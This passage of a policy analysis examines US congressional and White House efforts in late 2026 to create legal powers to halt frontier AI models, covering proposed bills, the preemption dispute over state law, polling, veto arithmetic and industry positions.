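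The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it calls for steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. But no court can enforce the accord, so it would be least useful against a company that decided to ignore it.

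Trump has been hostile to binding rules. Axios reported in September that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," and after the accord he vowed never to "stifle" the industry. Yet his administration took two Anthropic models off the market in June, so he may object less to halting a model than to a law that limits when he can. If so, he might be more willing to sign H.R. 9917, which would give the power to his own Homeland Security Secretary, than a bill creating a licensing system.

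Before the midterms Trump also promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, and they lost both chambers. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at no less than 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, so even a united Democratic Party would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

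Experts disagree about whether those Republicans exist. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University calling a bipartisan approach "possible, but not likely." Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have "seen the consequences of their inaction" and may cooperate.

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before January. He said on November 9 that it "can be done in a lame duck session," and nine days later House Democrats made him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post (Broadband Breakfast). But Republicans control the schedule until January 3, when any unpassed bill expires and must be reintroduced. Limits on chip exports have a better chance of passing this winter because House leaders of both parties support adding them to the annual defense bill.

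The new Congress may be slow to organize. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select House panel on AI because it would take over some of their work. But Moran and two Democrats now lead an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to investigate AI failures quickly and inform Congress, which would help with the shortage of facts in a crisis.

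### What the polls measure

Voters clearly care about AI, but most of the published polling doesn't ask about a halt power.

| Sponsor or source | What people were asked or said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | AI and data centers weighed heavily in their choice of candidate | More than half |
| Alliance for Secure AI, before the election | They wanted candidates who support AI safety | 81% |
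| Polling cited by Sanders, pollster not named | Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI | 81% |
| Poll in the sponsors' release for H.R. 9917 | They supported requiring a shutdown capability | 86% |

These are descriptions of the results, because most of the figures were reported without the exact questions. Crowell & Moring give wording for what is probably the same exit poll, in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That question combines two issues, and someone angry about a local data center's water use may have no opinion on training runs. The Alliance for Secure AI campaigns for H.R. 9917, and few people would tell any pollster they oppose safety. None of these results shows how voters would feel about an official shutting down a product they use.

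### The dispute over state law

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), combines ordinary regulation with a standby power. If the Commerce Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk," an emergency order could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, so the bill would cover the secret research project that H.R. 9917 misses. Crowell & Moring counts 11 cosponsors from both parties.

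The bill's main political problem is preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year override.

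One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI bill failed after the White House opposed it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a Washington panel on December 1 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued on the same panel that conflicting state rules could drive some services out of states where complying was too hard. Both have a point, but a three-year freeze gives up a lot for consistency when the technology changes every few months.

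Bullock suggests a narrower bargain in which federal rules on audits, disclosure and incidents would replace only the equivalent state laws. He expects most AI safety advocates who oppose the June draft would then support it or stay neutral. Trahan plans to go further by exempting stricter state laws. Lieu also insists on such an exemption, but Obernolte has not agreed to it. The exemption could win Trahan Democratic votes but lose the Republican co-author who made the bill bipartisan.

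Congress could avoid the dispute over preemption by passing a halt law alone, since an emergency order doesn't conflict with state reporting rules. But companies want a single national standard more than they want a halt law, so many of their allies in Congress would have little reason to vote for a bill without preemption.

### Which designs could pass

Requiring companies to be able to shut down their own systems has the widest support. Kennedy, Lieu and Moran all want this, although Paul's objection suggests that a bill needs to define precisely which models it covers. Letting the government order the shutdown is more divisive, and Kennedy promoted his bill partly by promising that officials would have no say.

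Even so, a government halt power has some unexpected supporters. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants officials to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. In his November 30 essay, Amodei proposed a law with five main parts, including a power for the government to block a frontier model's release, training run or internal use. According to Stanton, he wants a "well-defined administrative process" for such decisions, which is understandable after the June order against his company. He also wants a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes one version, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor.

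Amodei's support may not win many votes. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a post in the conservative magazine National Review, reported a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Rivals can also reasonably suspect a leading company of favoring rules that would keep it ahead. Casar, by contrast, complained that slowing down isn't enough and said Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control."

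Casar and Sanders's ban is probably the least likely proposal to become law. Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Its immediate pause goes too far even for Amodei, who calls pausing "infeasible and undesirable." The ban could still help a milder bill, because it might lead Republicans who fear a ban to accept a temporary halt power with strict limits instead.

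Neither chamber appears to have voted on any of these bills in the first days of December. To survive a veto, a bill would probably have to cover only the largest developers, limit how long officials could act alone, and either leave stricter state laws in place or replace them only with equivalent federal rules. The first two features might attract Republicans who distrust government control, but the third would still be a problem for any sponsor who needed support from both parties.
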